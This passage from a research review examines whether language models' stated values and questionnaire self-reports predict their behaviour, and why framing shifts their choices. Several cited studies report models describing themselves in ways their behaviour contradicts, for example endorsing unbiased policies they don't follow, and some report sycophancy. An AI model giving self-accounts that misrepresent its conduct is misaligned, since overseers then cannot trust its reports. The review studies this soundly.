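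A better test compares models' values with their behaviour outside the dilemmas. HarmBench measures whether models resist harmful requests, including requests for help with cybercrime and biological weapons, which the dilemmas don't cover. Across 28 models, six of the 16 values correlated significantly with HarmBench scores. Models that gave more weight to privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40) tended to be safer, while those that favoured sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48) tended to be less safe.

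These correlations are moderate. A correlation of 0.51 is like raising the share of safe models from about 25% to 75%, which is useful for deciding which models to examine first but not for concluding that a particular model is safe. After a strict correction for testing 16 values, only the correlation with sustainability would remain significant. The evidence is weaker still because several of the 28 models are closely related.

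Safety training, rather than the values themselves, may explain the link. It could make a model both cautious in the dilemmas and resistant to harmful requests. The model would then score highly on whichever values Claude had attached to the cautious actions. The forecast would still work, but counting risky choices might work equally well. Chiu and colleagues compared stated and revealed rankings for only two models, so their results can't show that stated rankings would have forecast HarmBench scores any worse.

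Stated preferences can predict behaviour very well when the behaviour closely resembles the question. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised users where to donate, and their advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

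The link nearly disappeared in tasks other than giving advice. In a reading test where correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no relationship. Slama and colleagues measured an advantage of less than one percentage point for preferred recipients. They found no effect in longer agent tasks.

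Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the same limit with seven models. Each model chose between outcomes, such as saving different groups of people or adopting different policies, and a ranking based on some of its choices predicted the others 94% of the time. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The tasks left room for improvement, because work written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time.

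Having preferences among causes is compatible with doing equally good work for all of them. A conscientious translator may care a great deal about which of two charities gets prize money and still translate equally well for both.

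## Self-report questionnaires compared with observed behaviour

Researchers can ask a model about its personality as well as its values. They use questionnaires from psychology, in which the respondent rates statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". If these self-reports predicted how a model behaves, they would be a very easy way to find out.

### Orderly profiles, unrelated behaviour

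In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' answers to self-report questionnaires match their behaviour. They gave the models the Big Five Inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. Each model answered every question 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperature settings.

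On self-report questionnaires, models trained to follow instructions scored higher on openness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism, than base models, which had only learned to predict text. Their Big Five scores also varied about 40% less. The traits were related much as they are in people. For example, higher conscientiousness went with better self-regulation.

Han and colleagues then gave 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several tasks adapted from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. Other tasks measured stereotyping, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagrees.

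Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour on tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose share of human-like links, 82%, was reliably above chance.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, and a model's runs differed only in the system prompt, the temperature and chance. Instruction training had also made the models' self-descriptions more consistent. When a model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, its descriptions vary too little to predict much about its behaviour.

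A further experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the self-reports. The researchers told the models to adopt an agreeable character, then checked whether they could tell from a run's scores which instructions it had received. The instruction changed the models' self-reports far more than their behaviour. An extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the run had used the agreeable character by about 52. For sycophantic behaviour, which goes with agreeableness in people, the factor was 1.03, and it was no higher than about 1.4 under any of the three ways of writing the character.

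A weak link between self-reports and behaviour in language models may not be unusual, because broad traits also predict particular acts poorly in people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review in which people's self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait correlated at only about 0 to 0.20.

Card games and moral dilemmas may be a poor sample of what models do. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses published records of agents working on software, research and other tasks. It derives six behavioural traits, such as how much a model plans, from 27,803 runs by 80 models. The correlations between these traits and Big Five self-reports had an average absolute value of 0.11. With 80 models, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.09.

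### A questionnaire written for language models

The Big Five may also be the wrong traits to ask about. Neuroticism may not be an important difference between language models, but some clearly refuse more requests or write longer answers than others. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about such tendencies. Most were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

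The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, and found five traits, measured by 100 of the statements.

Contreras observed the same traits in behaviour by sending each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. Three AI judges rated the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across the models.

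| Trait | Reliability of the scale (alpha) | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to and engages with the user) | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
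| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. People and AI judges agreed much better with each other, so the models differed in ways observers could see.

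Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is uncertain, because with only 25 models the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity was nearly unrelated to the number of words a model wrote (0.12) and more closely related to how often the model offered further help (0.35), so the scale may measure a habit of adding unrequested extras rather than length.

### Why a reliable scale can fail to predict

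The alpha in the table is Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a scale's reliability, or how consistently its items measure whatever they measure. For a scale of k statements whose scores correlate with one another at r on average, it is roughly:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The verbosity scale has 19 statements. If their average correlation is 0.45, alpha is 8.55/9.1, or 0.94. Alpha is calculated only from answers to the questionnaire, so even a perfect alpha can't show that the scale predicts behaviour. Measuring that property, called predictive validity, requires observing the behaviour.

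Suppose a thousand drivers rate 19 statements about how carefully they drive. Those with a high opinion of themselves agree with nearly all of them, and the more modest drivers agree with few. Alpha will be close to 1, and the drivers will probably give similar answers next month. But if self-regard is unrelated to how carefully people drive, the scale won't predict accidents.

Reliability does limit how well a scale can predict:

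highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the behaviour measure)

The models' self-reports hardly changed when Contreras repeated the questionnaire, and the human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62. The correlation between self-reported and rated guardedness could therefore have reached about 0.78, but it was −0.14, which is too low for noisy ratings to explain. The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits the correlation to about 0.55, so the observed 0.40 is a stronger result than it first appears.

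The deference scores also vary too little between models to predict much about differences in their behaviour. All 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves, so their scores fell between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone might conclude that it worked. However, the difference between the correlations only just reached statistical significance, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

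Sixty of the 300 items were more concrete scenarios, in which the model read a user's request and chose which of four replies it would be most likely to give. The scenarios targeted the same tendencies as the general statements, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The framing of a question can thus change a model's self-report. Contreras used only the general statements in the main comparison with behaviour, so the scenarios might have predicted behaviour better.

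### From a statement to a request for advice

Contreras's 20 requests each gave a trait the chance to appear, but they didn't correspond to particular statements in the questionnaire. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the two much more closely. Their method, STAR, turns a questionnaire statement into realistic cases in five steps:

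1. The researchers take a statement from a psychological questionnaire, such as one about putting yourself in another person's shoes when you are upset with them.
2. They rewrite it as a tendency in giving advice: "I recommend that when a person is upset at someone," they should try to see the other's side. They drop statements that have no such equivalent, for example about sweating when anxious, which leaves 155 of 260.
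3. A language model writes 16 dilemmas for each statement. In each one, a user asks for advice about two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it.
4. Three people check each dilemma, and it stays only if all three approve. Of 2,480 dilemmas, 2,262 passed.
5. The tested model replies in its own words, in at most two sentences, and must recommend one action. Another model then records which action it recommended.

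In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, while all the human raters preferred to wait.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models on four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The models also rated their agreement with the rewritten statements from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' advice only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of the human raters agreed, which excludes the trip to Iceland. This restriction is sensible because even a generally cautious adviser should recommend acting fast when that is clearly right.

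All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is hard to interpret because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't imply any particular share of impulsive recommendations. The model that wrote the dilemmas had instructions to make both actions plausible. Someone who believes people should usually think before acting might still recommend acting quickly in most of a set of dilemmas where waiting has drawbacks.

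Comparing ranks avoids this problem, but the self-reports still matched the models' advice poorly. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. A single model that agreed more strongly with one statement than with another didn't reliably follow the first more often in its advice. For several traits, the relationship was reversed.

The models' advice was stable, so random variation is unlikely to explain why their general ratings didn't match it. Even when people were evenly divided over a dilemma, the average model gave the same recommendation in more than 91% of its replies. However, this advice depended on the instruction to choose, and most models often replied neutrally without it.

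### Questions about one behaviour, in one conversation

Taubenfeld and colleagues' statements still described general tendencies. The best evidence for self-reports comes from much more specific questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) based their questions on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, according to which people's intentions to do a specific thing best predict whether they do it. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

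A question of this kind names the behaviour and its setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". For each task, Kocielnik and colleagues wrote two sets of questions about contrasting policies, such as careful and gain-seeking play. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Honesty here means expressing confidence that matches the model's accuracy and holds up on review. The implicit bias test measures how readily a model pairs social groups with stereotypical attributes.

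When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation with behaviour of 0.40 without the implicit bias task and 0.25 with it. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected implicit bias to differ because it is largely outside deliberate control. In the same setup, the best Big Five trait for each of the other tasks correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07.

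They then put the questionnaire and the task into separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how closely behaviour in the two set-ups matched.

| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
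| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

### A common cause or the earlier answer

Kocielnik and colleagues consider two explanations for a link between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour. Something stable in the model, such as the effects of its training, may shape both. Alternatively, the questionnaire may prime the model, because the questions and answers are still in the conversation when the task begins. Giving the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations removes the priming but would not remove a common cause.

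The sycophancy results fit priming, meaning that answering the questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The models' answers to the questionnaire were fairly similar in the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour was not. Models tended to adopt whichever policy the questions described, so a model that had just answered questions about independent judgment was more likely to stand by its own view.

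Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, though the evidence is provisional. Both conversations used the same system prompt and settings, which may account for some of the link. The two honesty policies, calibrated confidence and stable confidence, also aren't opposites, so the researchers couldn't use one of their checks.

Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. The link for Qwen3 235B, the most human-like model in Han and colleagues' study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

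For implicit bias, the link remained but was negative. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to express unbiased intentions more than it changes their associations. They compare this to the way people's efforts to suppress bias can backfire.

The negative correlation may have a simpler explanation in how behaviour was scored. The behaviour score changed sign depending on which policy the questions were about. Suppose a model shows the same moderate bias in every run, and rates its intention to categorise without bias at 5 and its intention to follow quick intuition at 2. Its behaviour fits the first policy badly and the second well, so the correlation is −1, although neither its intentions nor its bias changed. This would also explain why implicit bias matched almost perfectly across the two set-ups. The negative correlation would then mean that models endorse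 a policy they don't follow, not that stronger intentions make them more biased.

In either case, anyone who believed the stated intentions would be misled. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar reversal with questionnaires about sexism and racism. The models' scores correlated negatively with the sexism and racism they showed in practical tasks, including writing reference letters.

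Giving the models a character didn't restore the lost links between self-reports and behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 different character descriptions, the models' self-reports were mostly more consistent between conversations. But sycophancy still had almost no link with self-reports across conversations (0.09), and the link for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

### Pushing answers and actions from inside

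If answers and actions have a common cause inside the model, changing that cause should change both. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models using steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to push its output in some direction. The researchers applied the same vector while a model answered questionnaires and, separately, while it played the card game or a similar game about pumping up balloons.

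Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people, or of broad personalities, changed self-reports in 31 of 40 comparisons and behaviour in none of 40. Vectors built from a model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons but self-reports only weakly. Vectors built from direct instructions to take or avoid risk often changed both, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a general push towards larger quantities.

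This is good evidence that self-reported and actual risk-taking are largely separate in these four models. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because risk-taking was only weakly linked to self-reports to begin with and the models are far smaller than the leading ones. The models may not even have a single risk-taking tendency for the questionnaires to measure, since the vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

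### When self-reports predict behaviour

The positive and negative results differ in three ways, the first of which is how specific the questions are. The clearest evidence comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, where the correlation fell from 0.40 with specific questions to nearly zero with the Big Five, although the tasks and the shared conversation stayed the same. Specific questions can also predict behaviour across conversations, as they did for donation advice in Slama and colleagues' experiments.

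The second is whether the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, which can create a link between answers and behaviour that wouldn't otherwise exist. Han and colleagues, Contreras, and Taubenfeld and colleagues all found little or no link when the two were in separate conversations, but they also asked broader questions, so their results can't show how much the separation mattered.

The third is the type of behaviour. Sycophancy depends heavily on what else is in the conversation, so a questionnaire given in a separate conversation predicts it poorly. A model's confidence in factual answers depends less on the surrounding text, and the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour mostly held.

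Even for newer models, answers to specific questions don't reliably predict behaviour. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 23 multiple-choice questions about working habits to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One question was about what the model does when it can't meet all of a user's requirements. The study compared the answers with the models' most common behaviour in 86 everyday tasks. The answers matched the behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

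Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat. The models had similar habits, with an average overlap of 80% between the profiles of any two models. Assuming that a model worked like most others might therefore have predicted its habits better than its own answers did.

GPT-5.6 Terra did best in this test, describing 69.6% of its habits correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 34.8%, about the same as random guessing. Yet in Kocielnik and colleagues' study, Haiku had the strongest link between self-report and behaviour when both were measured in the same conversation, at 0.75, and this fell only to 0.65 in separate conversations. The two studies measure agreement differently, but evidently a model can do well on one check of its self-reports and badly on another.

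## Explanations for the shifts, tested against the cases

Researchers have proposed many reasons why a model might choose differently when an abstract decision is presented as a story. Most are versions of five explanations. More than one may apply to the same choice, but they make different predictions about which changes to the problem will affect it.

| Explanation | What happens | Prediction |
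|---|---|---|
| Learned associations | The setting triggers choices that go with such settings in human text | Irrelevant details matter, and the shifts resemble people's |
| Textbook recognition | The model recognises a famous problem and gives the standard answer | The answer stays the same when new payoffs make it wrong, and changes when the problem is disguised |
| Calculating or weighing | A bare problem leads the model to calculate, and a story leads it to weigh considerations | Anything that encourages calculation shrinks the shift |
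| Extra information | The story contains facts about goals, duties and side effects | Adding those facts to the bare version produces the same shift |
| Later training | Training as an assistant makes the model cautious or gives it a role to play | The shift is weak or absent before that training |

Developers first train a model to predict text, and "later training" means everything they do afterwards.

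### Four cards and a rule

The most thorough evidence for learned associations comes from the selection task, a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. These are D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, although the rule allows other letters to have a 3.

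Now suppose the cards stand for people, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people get this version right, by checking the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject of a problem changes how well people reason about it.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) first demonstrated the same pattern in language models. The 2024 journal version covers five models, including GPT-3.5. The models had to pick exactly two cards, so random guessing would succeed one time in six. All five did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though the advantage fell just short of statistical significance for two. The human participants did no better than guessing overall. The slowest 15% beat guessing,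 but only on the realistic rules.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways training on text could produce this effect. Models may copy the mistakes people make in writing, or they may learn for themselves that familiar content is a useful guide, because most of the text they have to predict is believable.

The effect persists in newer models. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 80 rules about obligations, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if blood is spilled, and 80 arbitrary rules. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved every problem about obligations but only 70% of the arbitrary ones. Qwen3-32B, another reasoning model, scored 98.8% and 60%. Weaker models often picked whichever cards matched the words in the rule and overlooked the word "not".

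Some of the reasoning models' answers that were scored as wrong may be correct. Under one of the arbitrary rules, a card that doesn't show a musical note must not have a word for a feeling on its other side. According to Abe and colleagues, the correct answer is to turn over the cards showing "%" and "Sad", but gpt-oss-120b also turned over "Fast". The prompt doesn't specify that every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other. A card that shows "Fast" doesn't show a musical note, so the rule literally applies to it. Similar gaps in the wording could explain up to 17 of this model's 24 wrong answers on arbitrary rules.

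Nobody needs to be told what could be on the two sides of a card about a nurse, so the familiar version of the task comes with information that the arbitrary version lacks. Some of the best-known evidence for learned associations may therefore support the extra-information explanation instead. The familiar version also changes the task from testing whether a rule is true to finding who breaks it, because a nurse without gloves breaks the rule but doesn't make it false.

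### Validity and plausibility inside a model

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, even if the premises are absurd. "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid as long as there are any canines. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models to judge whether syllogisms were valid. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B was right when it answered without writing out any reasoning.

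| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The content effect is the average advantage when plausibility points to the right answer:

content effect = ½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points

To see how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted its average internal activity just before it answered "invalid" from the average just before it answered "valid". The difference is a direction in the model's activity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using questions about whether single statements were true. In the two models they examined most closely, the similarity between the two directions was about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had almost no similarity to directions for two other concepts.

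They then pushed a model's activity along the plausibility direction while it was judging validity, and its verdict often flipped. Pushing along the validity direction flipped its judgments about truth. They also built a correction from the average difference in activity between the two tasks. Adding it cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2 and left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 82%. The effect fell from 21.3 points to 4.3 in Qwen3-14B. The paper also reports that Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but it gives the same 96.7% elsewhere for that model with written reasoning, so this may be a copying error.

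These interventions are good evidence that the overlap affects the models' judgments. The similarity figures are weaker evidence because the researchers sorted the arguments by the model's own answers. If a model too often calls plausible arguments valid, its "valid" group will contain more plausible conclusions, which automatically makes the validity and plausibility directions more alike. Written reasoning cut Qwen3-14B's content effect to 1.4 points, but across the models it didn't significantly change the similarity. A model can therefore represent validity and plausibility similarly and still distinguish them when it writes out its reasoning.

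Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test where the overlap comes from. They conjecture that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so the two properties rarely appear apart.

### Coffee, stew and foreign policy

Relying on content may often be sensible. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 models and 142 people short everyday scenarios. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79% of people correctly answered "colder". When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did.

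The models made similar mistakes, and Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, components that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to abstract relations, such as "north of", and others to the particular objects. Switching off the object heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

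This supports the explanation based on learned associations, at least where models resemble people. But GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, compared with 71% for people, and the two models' answers were less human-like. The answer about the stew is also more reasonable than it looks, because a listener may wonder why anyone would mention the stove and infer that Ali is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that most everyday problems depend on such details, so a reasoner who ignored them would usually do worse.

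Learned associations are harder to use as an explanation for decisions because there is often no correct answer to compare with. Payne uses the idea to explain why his models rarely escalated in geopolitical stories. He calls this "semantic dampening" and suggests that the language of statecraft activates a more restrained way of thinking. But human writing about foreign policy is also full of wars, so the same explanation would have fitted just as well if the models had escalated constantly. Researchers can test it by committing to a prediction in advance, as Wang, Lester and Srivastava did when they predicted more talking in their kitchen inspector game.

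### A distinction that doesn't affect the choice

Finding a feature of the story inside a model doesn't show that the feature influenced its choice. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied paper and realized losses. An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss, which becomes realized when they sell. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one.

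Walsh and Barkett found a direction in the activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, that separated the two situations, "realized" and "paper". It ranked 91% of new pairs of prompts correctly, and 81% of pairs that asked for a decision about risk. They then pushed the model along this direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median wager didn't change. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "realized" or "paper", with no clear difference between the two.

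The model may have encoded the distinction without using it, but the experiment can't rule out that the push was ineffective. In a separate check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each situation as paper or realized. A strong push towards "realized" raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%. If the push barely changed the model's labels, there was little reason to expect it to change the wager. The check was also flawed, because some prompts contained the instructions twice. The result comes from one layer of one small model.

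### Famous games in disguise

If a model is repeating a standard answer to a famous problem, disguising the problem should change its choice. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma step by step. Four older open models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

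| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options also renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Recognition explains the smallest model's behavior well, because that model defected reliably only when the prompt named the game. The larger models responded to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" instead, which looks more like a learned association.

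Naming the game made Llama 3 8B defect, but in Ong's experiments it made GPT-4o cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two well-known answers: defection, because it is the dominant strategy, and tit-for-tat, because it does well in repeated play. So the idea that models recognize the game and give the textbook answer can't predict a model's choice until we know which answer it learned. This idea also does not easily explain Robinson and Burden's results, in which models that named the dilemma still varied their choices from story to story.

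Models may still recognise the prisoner's dilemma when its name is removed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) omits both the name and the prison story to prevent this, but its prompts still contain the payoffs. Kimi K2.6 recognised the dilemma in prompts that avoided all the usual terms.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found a direction inside Llama 3 8B that did control its choice. Setting the model's activity along this direction to different values moved the probability of cooperation smoothly from 0% to 92.5%, and its text stayed fluent.

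Two of their other claims don't hold up. They report that how three models play when they reason matches the strength of a late internal lean towards cooperation. But they treat Llama 3 70B's score of 0.00 as full cooperation, when on their own scale 0 means constant defection and 2 means full cooperation. The model with the strongest lean defected the most. They also conclude that models fail to play the equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing theirs alone) because of cooperative wording rather than a lack of competence. Yet in 48 random games with neutral labels, even the best model came close to an equilibrium only 42% of the time.

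A stricter test changes the payoffs so that the standard answer is wrong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people often reject offers below about a third. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gave the second player 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any lower offer earns more. Of 12 open models, only R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, switched at the right point. It rejected offers of up to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above.

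Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorised human cut-off. However, the model had no cut-off in the ordinary game, where a memorised one should have appeared first. The model may instead have adjusted part of the way to the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40, which neither memory nor calculation explains.

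### Calculation and its limits

Some of the strongest evidence that models switch between calculating and weighing comes from results already described. The gain-loss effect disappeared in Payne's formulas, and newer models follow expected value more often, even in stories. Asking a model to reason can also change its choices. In Bin Tareaf's ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, telling Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

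A similar switch can occur without a story. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, models chose between two gambles and also priced each one. They tended to choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher, although calculating expected values would give the same ranking in both tasks. Higher reasoning settings reduced the mismatch, most for Anthropic's models and least for OpenAI's. But these settings also change other things, such as the length of the visible answer, which rose about tenfold, so the result doesn't prove that calculation reduced the mismatch.

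Other cases don't fit the idea of a clean switch. The older models in the Rethink Priorities experiments often calculated and weighed considerations in the same answer, and even models that are good at calculating, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, often changed their advice with the wording. Models seem to treat a calculation as one consideration among several, with newer models usually giving it more weight.

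### What later training adds

Later training can change a model's attitude to risk, as Ouyang, Yun and Zheng found with Mistral 7B. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares models at several stages of training and finds that further training changes their risk preferences more reliably than prompts or worked examples do.

A generally cautious model would be cautious in the bare version too, so general caution alone doesn't explain why a story would trigger more of it. Training might teach a model to be careful when people could get hurt, or to act as a responsible adviser. Claude Opus 5's behavior is consistent with this, since it was far more cautious in realistic cases than with small sums of money.

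Other results don't fit this explanation. When the options were worded as losses, most of the models Chandramouli and Gernand tested often gambled, even with lives at stake. Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference on logic puzzles between models with later training and those without it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that Llama 3 8B already had the internal lean towards cooperation before it was trained as an assistant. Ge and colleagues found that training in mathematics moved models closer to risk neutrality, so later training doesn't always favour caution.

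### Is the shift a mistake?

Unlike the other explanations, extra information can make a shift reasonable. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, changes to what the models were told or how they operated, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason, significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changes to presentation alone did so in only 8 of 71. Not all of the 56 shifts are justified, though, because some followed changes such as lowering the randomness of the model's answers.

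To check whether a shift is justified, a tester can list everything the story adds and ask whether each item would change a careful person's choice. The tester then adds the important facts to the bare version, or removes them from the story, and runs the problem again.

Ruth, for example, is choosing between a sure $40,000 and arbitration, which gives her a 50% chance of $100,000. Arbitration is worth $50,000 on average, so a new fact has to be worth more than $10,000 to reverse the ranking of the two options.

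| What the story adds | Would it change a risk-neutral person's choice? |
|---|---|
| The odds are a lawyer's estimate | Only if the estimate is probably too high, with a true chance of winning below 40% |
| Arbitration may involve fees | Yes, if they come to more than $10,000 |
| Wages are due on Friday | Yes, if paying them late would cost the clinic more than $10,000 |
| The business is a dental clinic | No |

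The wages matter even if Ruth would win, because arbitration is unlikely to finish by Friday. Suppose that paying late would cost her $15,000 in penalties and lost staff, and that only the settlement would arrive in time:

EV(settle) = $40,000
EV(arbitrate) = 0.5 × $100,000 − $15,000 = $35,000

Settling now has the higher expected value. The tester can put the same fact into the bare problem by adding that anyone who chooses option B pays a penalty of $15,000. For the story without the fact, the tester can give the clinic enough savings to cover the wages. Here are some invented results, showing how often a model takes the sure $40,000:

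| | No cost of late wages | Cost of late wages |
|---|---|---|
| Bare problem | 5% | 70% |
| Story | 25% | 90% |

The choice shifts by 85 points from the bare problem to the full story. The cost of late wages accounts for 65 of those points in both rows, and that part of the shift is justified. The other 20 points remain when the clinic has savings. They could be an error, but the tester should first look for facts missing from the list, such as the fees.

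The results could also show that the bare choice is mistaken. If the model still chose B in the bare problem after the tester added the penalty, the story would have helped the model notice it. People get similar help when they check a drinking-age rule instead of a rule about letters and numbers.

Listing the two actions in the opposite order gives a model no new information, but it lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points in Bin Tareaf's experiments. A reliable shift without new information is a mistake, whatever caused it.

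### What written reasoning can show

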